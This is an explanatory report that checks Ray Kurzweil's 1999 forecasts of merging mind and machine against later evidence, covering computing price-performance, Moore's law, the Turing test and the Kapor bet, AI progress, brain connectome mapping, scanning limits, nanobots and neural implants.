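# Ray Kurzweil's 1999 forecast of the merging of mind and machine, and how it has fared

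## What Kurzweil predicted, and which text carries the dates

In 1999 the American inventor Ray Kurzweil forecast that computers would match and then exceed human intelligence within a few decades, and that people would merge with their technology before the end of the twenty-first century. He gave years for most of the steps, so readers can compare the forecast with events.

By March 1999, Kurzweil had founded and sold four companies, and his inventions included a reading machine for the blind, according to *'Human' machines*, a review and interview in The Christian Science Monitor. He was also known as a forecaster. In his 1990 book, *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, he had predicted that a computer would defeat the world chess champion by 1998, and IBM's Deep Blue did so in 1997.

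Kurzweil made the forecast in two works from 1999. *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, a book Viking published in January, has separate chapters of predictions for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. "The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine", an article for *Scientific American*, makes much of the same argument.

### The 1999 article and its 2008 revision

Most people now read the 2008 article rather than the one from 1999. On Scientific American's website, *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008) opens with an editor's note that traces it to a 2008 special report on robots and omits any earlier printing. The magazine's contents page for that special edition, volume 18, issue 1s, lists it beside pieces on robot swarms and artificial muscles.

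The evidence for the earlier printing concerns another contributor, Robert White, a neurosurgeon at Case Western Reserve University who wrote about transplanting human heads. A reproduction of his article, *Head Transplants*, lists both "Your Bionic Future" and Kurzweil's title among related articles. Cornwell reported in *Your head in his hands* on October 29, 1999, that *Scientific American* had asked White for the article for a special issue on "Your bionic future". Together, these sources place Kurzweil's article in that issue and support a date of about autumn 1999. A search found neither a catalogue record with volume and page numbers nor a copy of the printed text.

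The missing print text matters because Kurzweil later revised the article. In the 2008 text, he describes the Human Genome Project as finishing in 2003 and calls *The Singularity Is Near*, published in 2005, "my recent book". He couldn't have written either passage in 1999, and he may have changed any of the dates when he added them. This report therefore counts a date as a 1999 prediction only if it appears in a source from that year.

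*The Web Within Us* (Kurzweil, 1999), an essay dated December 1, 1999, for the magazine *Business 2.0*, is the closest substitute for the lost wording. It shares much with the 2008 text, including the example of a paralysed stroke patient at Emory University who controlled a computer through a brain implant, and a nearly identical sentence on how fast computing had grown. Some details differ, such as the size of the scan of a condemned killer's body, which Kurzweil used as an early example of brain scanning. It is 10 billion bytes in the essay and 15 billion in the 2008 text. Further evidence from 1999 comes from the Monitor's interview, a June interview titled *Man and Machine Become One* (Kurzweil, 1999), and a review of the book that autumn, *Where Shall the Mind Look for Itself?* (Talbott, 1999).

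### From cheap computing to merger

Kurzweil's forecast starts with hardware. He compared brains and computers by calculations per second, and estimated the human brain's capacity at 20 million billion. Once a $1,000 computer reached that figure, an ordinary buyer could afford the raw capacity for human-level intelligence.

Kurzweil called computing capacity "a necessary but not sufficient condition" in 1999 and again in 2008. A machine would also need what he called the software of intelligence. Programmers could write rules by hand, or let self-organising methods such as neural networks (simplified mathematical models of brain cells) learn patterns. He expected most from a third route, reverse-engineering the brain, which meant scanning it, working out how it processes information, and copying those methods in a machine. In the 2008 text he proposed slicing and imaging a frozen brain, improving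 noninvasive scanners, or sending hypothetical robots called nanobots through the capillaries to record the brain from inside. He added that people could understand the brain's methods without seeing every connection, because each region is highly redundant.

Kurzweil predicted that machines would reach human-level intelligence and then surpass it, mainly because they can copy what they learn. A person who learns French cannot transfer the knowledge to a friend, since it consists of patterns of connections among neurons that nobody can read out quickly. Kurzweil told an interviewer in June 1999 that one machine could pass the same skill to millions of others at once. He also predicted that machines would later design their own successors without human help.

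In 1999, doctors already used neural implants, devices that record from neurons or stimulate them, to treat the symptoms of Parkinson's disease. Kurzweil expected implants to go from repairing lost functions to improving perception, memory and reasoning in healthy people. In the December essay, nanobots would do much of this instead. They would replace signals from the real senses with signals from a virtual world, and ultimately expand human memory a trillionfold.

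The next step is uploading, which the article calls downloading. It means recreating a particular person's mind in a computer from a scan of the brain, and it requires a much more detailed scan than reverse-engineering does. A researcher can skip redundant detail when learning the brain's general methods, but according to the account Scientific American published in 2008, a scan to copy one person must capture the location, connections and contents of every neuron and synapse, along with the concentrations of the chemicals that carry signals between them. Kurzweil left open whether the result would be the same person.

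By this stage, Kurzweil expected people to have machine parts and machines to use designs taken from people. He ended this sequence of predictions by asking what would still separate a brain that implants had enhanced a millionfold from a machine intelligence that began as a copy of a brain.

The steps overlap in time. For instance, he expected enhancing implants in the 2020s, before anyone had mastered the software of intelligence.

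### The law of accelerating returns and Moore's law

Kurzweil based his confidence on what he named the law of accelerating returns. It holds that evolutionary processes, including technology, speed up exponentially because each advance helps to produce the next, so the time between important events shrinks. In the 2008 text, he gives examples from biology and technology. The first multicellular life took billions of years to evolve, while the primates took millions, and he judged that the first two decades of the twentieth century brought as much technological progress as the whole of the nineteenth. The law is Kurzweil's own generalisation, not an established law of science. The philosopher John Searle made this point about the book's broader laws in The New York Review of Books, and described the book as "an extended reflection on the implications of Moore's Law".

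Moore's law is much narrower. In the mid-1960s, Intel co-founder Gordon Moore observed that engineers were doubling the density of transistors on integrated circuits every 12 months. In the mid-1970s he revised the doubling time to about 24 months. Transistors are the switches that carry out a chip's calculations. When they are made smaller, more of them fit on a chip and each runs faster. In his 2000 talk *The Human Machine Merger*, Kurzweil put the combined effect at twice as many transistors running twice as fast every 24 months, or four times the computing power. This is the same as doubling every year, which explains why the 2008 text gives a doubling time of 24 months for transistor density but 12 months for computer speed per dollar.

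A transistor cannot shrink below the size of the atoms in it. In the same talk, Kurzweil passed on an estimate from Intel managers that the key features would be only a few atoms wide within 12 to 15 years. He still expected computing to keep improving exponentially, based on its history. He had plotted the speed that $1,000 would buy, in constant dollars, for 49 calculating machines, starting with the punch-card equipment of the 1890 United States census. By his figures, this price-performance doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year after that. Much of the growth came before the integrated circuit existed, so Moore's law could not have caused it. In *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (Spicer, 2009), an oral history recorded by the Computer History Museum, Kurzweil counted Moore's law as the fifth paradigm in computing. Each time one kind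 of hardware had reached its limits, another had replaced it, and he expected the same to happen again.

Kurzweil named several candidates for the next kind of computing hardware, and in the book he expected three-dimensional chips to come first. The December 1999 essay lists carbon nanotube circuits, three-dimensional chips, and optical, crystalline, DNA and quantum computing. The 2008 list is similar and begins with "computing cubes" of thousands of circuit layers. The historical argument gives some reason to expect a successor to the flat silicon chip, but much less reason to expect it on time, because earlier changes of hardware do not show how soon any of the candidates would be ready.

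Kurzweil also answered the objection that he was simply extending trend lines and ignoring whatever might change them. In the article that Scientific American keeps online, he replied that an evolutionary process improves its own means of improvement. He said it needs only the order it has already built up and the chaos of its surroundings, which supplies new options, and that both are "essentially without limit". The law is an argument for continued acceleration, but the dates in the forecast depend on the doubling times Kurzweil read off his graph and on his estimate of the brain's capacity, so they could be wrong even if the law holds.

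### The dated claims

The table sets the 1999 dates beside those of 2008. Entries for the book refer to *The Age of Spiritual Machines*.

| Claim | Date in the 1999 texts | Date in the 2008 text |
|---|---|---|
| A $1,000 computer matches the processing power of one human brain | 2019 in Kurzweil's December essay; around 2020 in the book | Around 2020 |
| Moore's law ends | By 2020 in the book | Around 2019 |
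| Neural implants enhance healthy people | 2020s | 2020s |
| Detailed scans or maps of the whole human brain | 2020 to 2025 in The Christian Science Monitor; within 30 years, using nanobots, in Kurzweil's June interview | By the third decade of the century |
| The software of intelligence | No date found for the software itself; machines routinely pass the Turing test by 2029 in the book | Largely mastered by 2029 |
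| An average personal computer equals 1,000 human brains | 2029 | 2029 |
| Realistic virtual reality, shared with other people | 2030 | 2030 |
| Uploading a person | Possible by 2029 or the 2030s and routine by 2040 in The Christian Science Monitor | No date |
| $1,000 of computing equals all human brains | None found | 2055, give or take "a year or two" |
| Human and machine merge, or no clear distinction remains | By the second half of the century in Kurzweil's December essay; by 2099 in the book | Before 2100 |

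The Turing test in the fifth row is a test in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation.

Most of the dates barely moved in nine years. At the start of 1999 the book already predicted a brain-equivalent computer "by around the year 2020", so the later change from 2019 to "around 2020" is not a retreat. The book's chapter on 2019 adds a third version, in which the machine costs $4,000 in 1999 dollars. Anyone grading this prediction has to choose among the three, though a year or two makes little difference. The Monitor's report contains a larger error, giving the brain's capacity as 20 billion calculations per second instead of the December essay's 20 million billion, which is a million times as many.

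Uploading has the least settled date. Kurzweil told The Christian Science Monitor that by 2029 it would be possible to scan a brain, record every detail relevant to its processing and recreate those processes in a computer, and that this would be routine by 2040. In *The Story of the 21st Century* (2000), an interview MIT Technology Review published less than a year later, he said scanning and "reinstantiating" people would be routine in the second half of the century.

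Some predictions have no fixed year, so their deadlines depend on which text is used. In the 2008 text, Kurzweil predicts that machines will show the full range of human intellect, emotions and skills "within a quarter of a century", or by 2033. A reader who mistakes the web page for the 1999 article would count from 1999 and get 2024.

The wording of each prediction matters as much as its date. The Monitor's summary says "most people" will have neural implants in the 2020s, while the December essay and the 2008 text predict that implants will improve human abilities in that decade without saying how many people will have them. A small group of healthy users would largely meet the second version but fall far short of the first. The predictions about virtual reality in 2030 differ in a similar way. In 2008 Kurzweil described meeting a friend in a virtual game preserve that would seem "compellingly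 real", without specifying the equipment in that passage. In December 1999 he had set a stricter standard, predicting an experience as detailed and subtle as ordinary reality that would need no equipment beyond what people already had in their heads. A headset, however good, could satisfy only the 2008 wording.

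## Checking the forecasts of computing power and machine intelligence

Kurzweil based his date for the brain-equivalent computer on a calculation in chapter 6 of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He gave the brain 100 billion neurons with about 1,000 connections each, for a total of 100 trillion. He assumed that every connection performs 200 calculations a second and that they all work at once. That gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, the figure he gave as 20 million billion in his December essay.

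Kurzweil started from his estimate that $2,000 of neural computer chips could perform about 2 × 10⁹ connection calculations a second in 1997. Doubling that every year for 23 years gives 1.7 × 10¹⁶ in 2020, which is close enough to his figure for the brain for a forecast of this kind. The famous version of the prediction is about a $1,000 computer, which would have half the computing power and so match the brain one year later if power doubles annually.

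The forecast depends far more on the doubling time than on the estimate of the brain's computing power. If the doubling time is two years, $2,000 buys about 6 × 10¹² calculations per second in 2020, roughly 3,000 times less than with yearly doubling, and computers at that price don't match the brain until about 2043. If the brain needs ten times as much computing as Kurzweil thought, yearly doubling makes up the difference in a little over three years.

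The later hardware dates rest on the same yearly doubling. Ten doublings after 2019 multiply computing power by 1,024, so a personal computer would equal 1,000 brains in 2029. Matching ten billion brains takes about 33 doublings from 2020, which gives 2053, close to the 2055 in the 2008 text. If computing power doubled every two years instead, those milestones would move to about 2063 and 2110.

### What $1,000 actually bought

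Graphics cards are the fairest test, because they perform many simple calculations in parallel and can run neural networks. Their speed depends on the precision of the arithmetic. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses 32-bit numbers, which hold about seven decimal digits, and notes that newer chips often run faster in less precise formats. Neural networks tolerate lower precision, so one could reasonably count the faster figures too.

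In 2019, Nvidia's RTX 2080 Super cost $699 and could perform 11.1 trillion 32-bit operations a second. The RTX 3080, which replaced it at the same price in September 2020, could perform nearly 30 trillion, according to Hexus' *GA102 as GeForce RTX 3080*. At that price, $1,000 worth of computing power still fell short of Kurzweil's estimate for the human brain by a factor of about 470. *NVIDIA Announces the GeForce RTX 30 Series* (2020) reported 119 trillion operations a second for the newer card with 16-bit numbers, which reduces the factor to about 120.

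A more recent card closes little of the gap at 32-bit precision. The FPS Review's *NVIDIA Delivers 57-Page Whitepaper on RTX “Blackwell” GPUs* gives a launch price of $999 for the RTX 5080, which went on sale in January 2025 and which Nvidia still listed in 2026. The core count and clock speed in NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5080* work out to about 56 trillion 32-bit operations a second. Nvidia advertises 1,801 trillion "AI" operations a second, but that figure depends on 4-bit arithmetic, in which a number can take only 16 values. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Blackwell architecture deep dive* showed that, at equal precision, the larger RTX 5090 was only 27% faster than its predecessor.

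The brain estimate is at least as uncertain as the choice of precision. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith compared several methods of estimation, including counting the signals that pass between neurons, scaling up from computer models of the retina, and working from the brain's energy use. He estimated a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second, and thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. Kurzweil's figure is near the top of that range.

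The table shows how many brains $1,000 of each card would equal at launch prices.

| Card and precision | Brain = 10¹³ | Brain = 10¹⁵ | Brain = 2 × 10¹⁶ (Kurzweil) | Brain = 10¹⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3080 (2020), 32-bit | 4 | 1/23 | 1/470 | 1/2,300 |
| RTX 3080 (2020), 16-bit | 17 | 1/6 | 1/120 | 1/590 |
| RTX 5080 (2025), 32-bit | 6 | 1/18 | 1/350 | 1/1,800 |
| RTX 5080 (2025), 4-bit | 180 | 1.8 | 1/11 | 1/55 |

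By Kurzweil's own estimate of the brain's computing power, the prediction failed in 2020, and a 2025 graphics card still fell short at every numerical precision. By Carlsmith's lowest estimate, it had come true by 2019. If the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, the result is borderline even for the 2025 card. Nvidia's 4-bit figure assumes that the chip can skip half of the numbers as zeros, and without that shortcut $1,000 buys slightly less computing power than one brain has. Kurzweil published his brain estimate together with his date, so "failed" is the fairest grade. Adjusting for inflation since 1999 would improve the results by less than a factor of two, but a complete computer costs more than its graphics card.

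Broader data show a similar trend. *Trends in GPU price-performance*, by the research group Epoch AI, examined 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021 and found that performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years for 32-bit arithmetic and about every 2.3 years for 16-bit. Growth has been faster lately in data centres, where Epoch AI found that performance per dollar, adjusted for precision, rose about 49% a year for AI chips sold from 2023 to 2025, doubling every 1.7 years. If the 32-bit speed of $1,000 cards doubled every 1.7 years from 2025, it would reach Kurzweil's brain figure in about 2039. If it doubled every 2.46 years, it would do so in about 2046.

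Some claims about chips come close to yearly doubling. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, spoke of a 25-fold improvement every five years, which means doubling about every 13 months. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) criticises this "Huang's law" for comparing older chips at 16 bits with newer ones at 4 bits. Its own estimate of progress is little more than half as high. Designers also cannot keep halving the number of bits, since few remain.

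Computing power in 2020 fell short of Kurzweil's forecast by a factor of about 200, but a moderate error in the growth rate, compounded over 23 years, was enough to produce that gap. In 2020, $2,000 worth of RTX 3080s could perform about 85 trillion 32-bit operations a second. That is about 15 doublings from his 1997 starting point, or one every 18 months. The comparison is rough because his starting figure counts connection calculations rather than 32-bit operations.

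The next hardware milestone, a computer equal to 1,000 brains in 2029, would need 2 × 10¹⁹ calculations per second, about 11,000 times the RTX 5080's speed even at 4-bit precision.

### Moore's law and the successors to silicon

Moore's law had already slowed by 2019, but it did not stop around then. In 2015 Intel's chief executive, Brian Krzanich, said the company was taking closer to two and a half years than two to move from one generation of chips to the next. Transistors kept shrinking after 2019, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC began mass-producing "5-nanometre" chips in 2020, "3-nanometre" chips in 2022 and "2-nanometre" chips in 2025. Those names are marketing labels, and the transistors' main features are still many atoms wide. Kurzweil was therefore about right that the old pace would fail by 2020, but wrong that transistors would have reached atomic limits by then.

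Nothing has replaced silicon. In 2019 MIT engineers built a working microprocessor from carbon nanotubes with more than 14,000 transistors, while the silicon chip in the RTX 3080 a year later had 28 billion. Light carries data between machines in a data centre, but electronic chips still do nearly all the calculating. Kurzweil's forecast of three-dimensional chips, the technology he expected first, has fared better. Manufacturers now stack memory in many layers, including the memory beside AI processors. The processors have improved mostly through specialised silicon designs and lower-precision arithmetic, neither of which is the new paradigm he had in mind.

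### Machine intelligence by 2029, skill by skill

Kurzweil still expects human-level AI around 2029, according to *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (2026), a Hungarian news report published by itmania.hu in September. With three years left, it is too early to confirm or reject the forecast, and AI has progressed much further in some skills than in others.

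Kurzweil's forecast is best supported in mathematics, where machines are now far more capable than nearly all people. In "Quantifying the mathocalypse" (December 2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. The previous record for a whole year was four.

AI models do less well at ordinary professional work. In "How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?" (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own research and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against that standard, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempts and miss the key findings, though two Claude models matched a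 contractor at analysing a data centre. One organisation's tasks are a small sample, but they resemble a job more than an examination does, and the results count against any claim that AI has reached human level in every area.

Machines lag furthest behind in physical movement, which the 2008 text includes in the full range of human skills they were to show. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil predicts that by 2027 AI will control robots well enough to do simple tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. This was still a prediction in November 2026, which suggests that robots are far from matching people in a kitchen or on a building site.

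Kurzweil also expected machines to claim convincingly that they have feelings. He did not say that they would be conscious, and in the 2008 text he argued that no objective test could settle the matter. The forecast is therefore about what people come to believe, and they disagree. Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, told Fortune (*Will AI ever attain consciousness?*, 2026) that he expects a significant share of researchers, perhaps most, to treat AI systems as serious candidates for consciousness relatively soon. In the same article, Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft AI, says flatly that AIs are not conscious, but warns of a "growing chorus" who think that they are or soon could be. His warning is evidence that machines have persuaded some people. Kurzweil also predicted general acceptance, which has not happened. In December 1999 he had expected machines to claim to be human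 as well, but commercial assistants normally do not.

The last skill is building better machines. The independent evaluator METR studied Anthropic's internal data for its "Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026" (November 2026) and estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It also estimated that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the estimate. If the estimate is right, AI research now fits a central part of Kurzweil's argument, that technology speeds up its own development. However, his milestone was machines that create their successors without human help, and people still direct the work.

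Erdil gives AI around a 20% chance of surpassing every human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo, the other guest in Patel's interview, gives it more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Surpassing every expert is a harder standard than Kurzweil's, so his 2029 forecast is a serious possibility even by Erdil's estimate.

### The Turing test and the bet with Mitchell Kapor

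Kurzweil's clearest forecast for 2029 in the book is that machines will routinely pass the Turing test. Machines have already passed a short version, which Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California San Diego ran for *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). In each round a judge exchanged text messages with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was the person. The judges were undergraduates and paid online participants.

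Judges chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real human in 73% of its rounds when it had instructions to play a particular kind of young person. Meta's Llama 3.1 won 56% of its rounds with the same instructions, while ELIZA, a simple chat program from the 1960s, won 23%. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 fell to 36%. The instructions mattered so much because companies train their assistants to be helpful, and constant helpfulness from a stranger doesn't sound human.

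In 2002 Kurzweil bet Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, that a computer would pass a much harder version of the Turing test by the end of 2029. According to an unofficial copy of the bet's page, Kapor and Kurzweil (2002), *Bet 1*, the $20,000 stake will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does.

*A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) sets out the rules for the test. Three judges each interview one computer and three people by text, spending two hours with each candidate, so a trial takes 24 hours of conversation. A session needs at least three trials. To pass, the computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three people.

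The 2025 experiment doesn't settle the bet, because two hours give a judge time to return to an earlier answer, teach the candidate something new or probe for an inconsistency, all of which are hard to do in five minutes. When the organisers of a 2014 contest announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test, Kurzweil rejected the claim and posted a transcript to show the chatbot's failings. He expected a long period of dubious claims before a real pass, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014).

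The bet is still open, and forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus favour Kurzweil. In response to a question from Barnett (2020), they give an 85% chance that an AI will pass the test under the bet's terms. Their median date for an AI to pass a long test with informed, hostile judges is May 2029.

Winning the bet might settle less than the two men imagined in 2002. Rapaport's *Has AI Succeeded?* (2026) describes people who accept that language models have passed the Turing test but deny that the models are intelligent. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026) notes that researchers largely abandoned the test as a formal benchmark years ago. Epoch AI's results show why a conversational test is a poor measure of human-level ability, since a model can converse very well and still miss the main finding in a dataset.

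### A different route to machine intelligence

Kurzweil listed neural networks among the ways to create the software of intelligence, but he expected success to come from copying the brain. Developers built large language models without copying the brain. They start with a transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017, and train it to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of writing. After each prediction, an algorithm calculates how much each of the network's billions of adjustable numbers contributed to the error and changes them slightly to reduce it. Developers then train the model further on human ratings of its answers and on problems with checkable solutions, such as those in mathematics and programming.

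Neuroscience contributed the original idea of an artificial neuron and some later inspiration, but no step in the process requires a brain scan or knowledge of how the brain reasons. Kurzweil correctly included learning networks in his list but misjudged which method would matter most.

Kurzweil expected cheap computing to put brain-scale power within an ordinary buyer's reach. Instead, AI companies bought vast numbers of chips and charged for access to the resulting systems. Epoch AI's sales figures show spending on the chips it tracks rising from about $4 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, while performance per dollar rose about two and a half times. Larger budgets therefore added much more computing power than better value did, which is why machine intelligence could stay near Kurzweil's schedule even though his $1,000 computer missed its date.

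The difference in route also affects the outcome of an argument from 2011. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves attacked Kurzweil's timetable in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, an essay for MIT Technology Review. They argued that faster hardware was not enough, because human-level software would require a deep scientific understanding of the mind, which does not grow exponentially. They described a "complexity brake" that slows progress because the more scientists learn about a natural system, the more special cases and new theories they need. They also doubted that AI could get around the problem, since its programs were brittle. A program that played superb chess could not use that skill in any other game.

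Kurzweil replied in the same magazine with *Don't Underestimate the Singularity*. He argued that the brain's design must be simpler than its wiring suggests, because the genome that specifies it would compress to about 50 million bytes. He said most of the brain's complexity comes from repeating patterns and from learning. He also pointed to Watson, the IBM system that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* that year with knowledge drawn from about 200 million pages of text.

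Allen and Greaves were largely right about neuroscience. Brain mapping has advanced, but nobody can yet explain human reasoning well enough to program it. They were wrong that AI had to wait for such an explanation. Training on text produced single networks that can write, program and prove theorems, which is the breadth they thought AI lacked. Kurzweil's argument from the genome remains untested, since developers never needed a simple design from the brain. His Watson example has held up better, because Watson gained knowledge by processing text that people had already written. The complexity brake could still slow progress on the remaining skills if judgement or physical dexterity requires an understanding that more training does not supply.

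## Checking the forecasts of brain scanning, implants and uploading

AI developers built large language models without mapping the brain, but uploading someone requires a scan of that person's brain, and an implant that improves thinking must exchange signals with living neurons. Kurzweil proposed three ways to scan a brain: slice a dead one, image a living one from outside, or send nanobots through its capillaries.

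### Slicing a preserved brain

Slicing is the only method that has produced a complete connectome, a map of a brain's neurons and the connections between them. Kurzweil wanted the images to show every neuron and connection, as well as the concentrations of neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between neurons.

Neuroscientists now do much of this, although they preserve the tissue with chemicals instead of freezing it. An electron microscope images the tissue layer by layer, in detail as fine as a few nanometres (billionths of a metre). Software traces each neuron from one layer to the next, and people correct its mistakes.

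The newest complete map covers the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly, which together are the size of a poppy seed. According to UKRI's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*, the team cut the tissue into 66 pieces, then repeatedly scanned the surface of each piece and shaved off a thin layer. Seven electron microscopes ran for a year. The project took ten years and 44 person-years of manual checking, according to 新智元's *果蝇版黑客帝国来了* (2026), a Chinese technology report.

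These maps still lack much of the chemistry that Kurzweil wanted. Electron microscopes show shapes well but reveal little about neurotransmitters or the receptors that respond to them, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025). A newer method, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue until a light microscope can resolve its synapses, and it preserves chemical labels. Researchers have used it to trace neurons in small pieces of mouse cortex, but not yet in a whole mammalian brain.

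### From a fly to a human

The US National Library of Medicine put the scan of the executed prisoner online. Kurzweil gave its size in 2008 as 15 billion bytes. Technicians had photographed cross-sections one millimetre apart, and each pixel showed an area about a third of a millimetre wide. Kurzweil acknowledged that this resolution was far too coarse.

Mapping a connectome requires a resolution of about 10 nanometres. One cubic millimetre contains 10¹⁵ cubes 10 nanometres wide, and a human brain occupies about 1.2 million cubic millimetres. At one byte per cube, the scan would fill 1.2 × 10²¹ bytes, or 1.2 zettabytes. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate 2 to 2.8 zettabytes. Even 2 zettabytes is about 130 billion times as much data as the prisoner's scan, which covered his whole body.

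The table compares that target with what researchers have imaged. A terabyte is 10¹² bytes and a petabyte is 10¹⁵.

| Tissue | Neurons | Synapses | Image data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain of a female fruit fly (FlyWire, 2024) | 139,255 | Over 50 million | About 100 terabytes |
| Brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly (2026) | 166,700 | 124 million | Over 100 terabytes |
| 1 mm³ of mouse cortex (MICrONS, 2025) | About 120,000 | 523 million | 1.6 petabytes |
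| 1 mm³ of human cortex (2024) | About 16,000 | About 150 million | 1.4 petabytes |
| Whole human brain | About 86 billion | About 100 trillion | 2 to 2.8 zettabytes |

The female fly's map comes from FlyWire, a project in which scientists and trained proofreaders correct the software's tracing. It began with 21 million images from Davi Bock's laboratory, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026). The male fly's map is the largest brain map to date, according to Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*. The two mammalian samples contain more data but are fragments, and most of their neurons still await proofreading. People had fully checked only 104 neurons in the human sample.

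### Imaging a living brain

In the 2008 text, Kurzweil wrote that recent scanners could already "image individual interneuronal connections in a living brain" and show them firing. But in the next sentence he wrote that scanners would be able to resolve connections in the future, as he had also written in December 1999.

The claim was true only of a few connections in laboratory animals. By 2008, scientists could watch individual synapses in a living mouse with a laser microscope, but they had to open or thin the skull first, and they saw only a small patch near the surface. No scanner could do this through a human skull then, and none can as of 2026.

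The gap is large even with Iseult, the most powerful magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) magnet yet used on people. In 2024 French researchers published human brain images from Iseult in which each element measured 0.2 by 0.2 by 1 millimetre. At the density of the human sample in the table, that volume holds about 640 neurons and 6 million synapses.

Kurzweil expected brain scanning to improve rapidly because he considered computation the main element in higher-resolution imaging. Signal strength is the harder limit. Halving the width of an image element in all three dimensions cuts its signal to an eighth, and making up the loss by averaging repeated scans takes 64 times as long. Faster computers help clean up an image but can't remove that limit.

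Invasive methods do better in animals. Researchers have recorded about a million neurons at once in the mouse cortex, but Zanichelli and colleagues found that nobody had yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons simultaneously at single-neuron resolution, even in a roundworm.

### Nanobots in the capillaries

In 1999 Kurzweil considered nanobots the most viable way to scan a brain and expected them to be feasible by 2030. By 2008 he thought they were at least a couple of decades away. A nanobot would have to fit through a capillary less than a hundredth of a millimetre wide, carry its own power and radio, and detect connections between neurons on the other side of the vessel wall.

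Nobody has built a robot that can scan the brain from inside its capillaries. In December 2025 engineers at the universities of Pennsylvania and Michigan reported swimming robots with onboard computers that measured about 200 by 300 by 50 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre). A typical capillary is about 8 micrometres wide. Kurzweil noted that transistors had been shrinking about fivefold in each dimension every decade. If robots shrank at that rate, they would fit in a capillary in the late 2040s. The current robots also run on light, which does not reach deep into the brain, and no one has shown how a sensor inside a capillary could read the wiring around it.

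### Complete maps by 2030 and the genome analogy

The earliest version of the mapping forecast, which The Christian Science Monitor gave as 2020 to 2025, has already failed. The later forecast of 2030 will almost certainly fail too. Researchers have imaged one cubic millimetre of a human brain at the necessary resolution, which is about a millionth of the whole. Reaching a whole brain takes about 20 doublings, so even if the volume had doubled every year since 2024, the imaging would finish in about 2044.

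In the 2008 wording, Kurzweil promised maps of the brain's "computationally relevant features", so a coarser map might meet the forecast if most of the detail turned out to be redundant. But neuroscientists don't yet know which features are relevant, so nobody could show that such a map was complete.

Kurzweil answered doubts about brain mapping by pointing to the Human Genome Project. It had seemed impractical at first, but sequencing capacity doubled every year and the project finished on time. Brain mapping has also become cheaper, though much more slowly. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that reconstructing one neuron cost $16,500 for the first roundworm connectome, published in 1986, and costs roughly $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At that rate, the cost has halved about every five years.

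Mapping the human brain's 86 billion neurons at $100 each would cost $8.6 trillion, compared with about $3 billion for the genome project. The price would have to halve between 11 and 12 times to close that gap, which would take about 12 years at Kurzweil's pace or 60 at the historical one. Better AI could shorten this considerably, since recent software has cut some tracing errors tenfold or more. But human neurons are larger and more complicated than a young fish's, so $100 is probably too low a starting price.

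The genome project also shows that a complete dataset can explain little. In *Can You Live Forever?*, Zimmer recalls that scientists had expected about 100,000 protein-coding genes and found about 20,000, many with unknown functions. Kurzweil acknowledged this problem in *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), where he said that having the genome would not mean that scientists fully understood how it worked. The analogy therefore supports his claim that mapping gets cheaper, but does not indicate when scientists will understand the map.

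### Implants that restore lost abilities

Three kinds of implant existed when Kurzweil made his forecast. Cochlear implants converted sound into electrical pulses for the auditory nerve. Deep brain stimulators calmed overactive cells and reduced tremor in nearly 80% of Parkinson's patients, according to research that Cartwright and Finkelstein (2002) cite. The third kind let a paralysed person control a computer. In 1998 the Emory surgeon Roy Bakay placed two small cones in the motor cortex of a stroke patient known as J.R., who could not move or speak. One cone moved a cursor up and down and the other moved it left and right, so J.R. could slowly type messages.

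Cochlear implants and electrodes for Parkinson's disease became ordinary medicine. By about 2010, more than 180,000 people had the implants and 30,000 had the electrodes, according to Zimmer. Brain–computer interfaces like J.R.'s are still experimental. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that in November 2026 Musk's company said US regulators had approved LINK, which it called the country's first pivotal trial of an implantable interface. A pivotal trial gathers the main evidence for permission to sell a device. More than 30 people had taken part in Neuralink's earlier work, and the company did not announce how many would join LINK.

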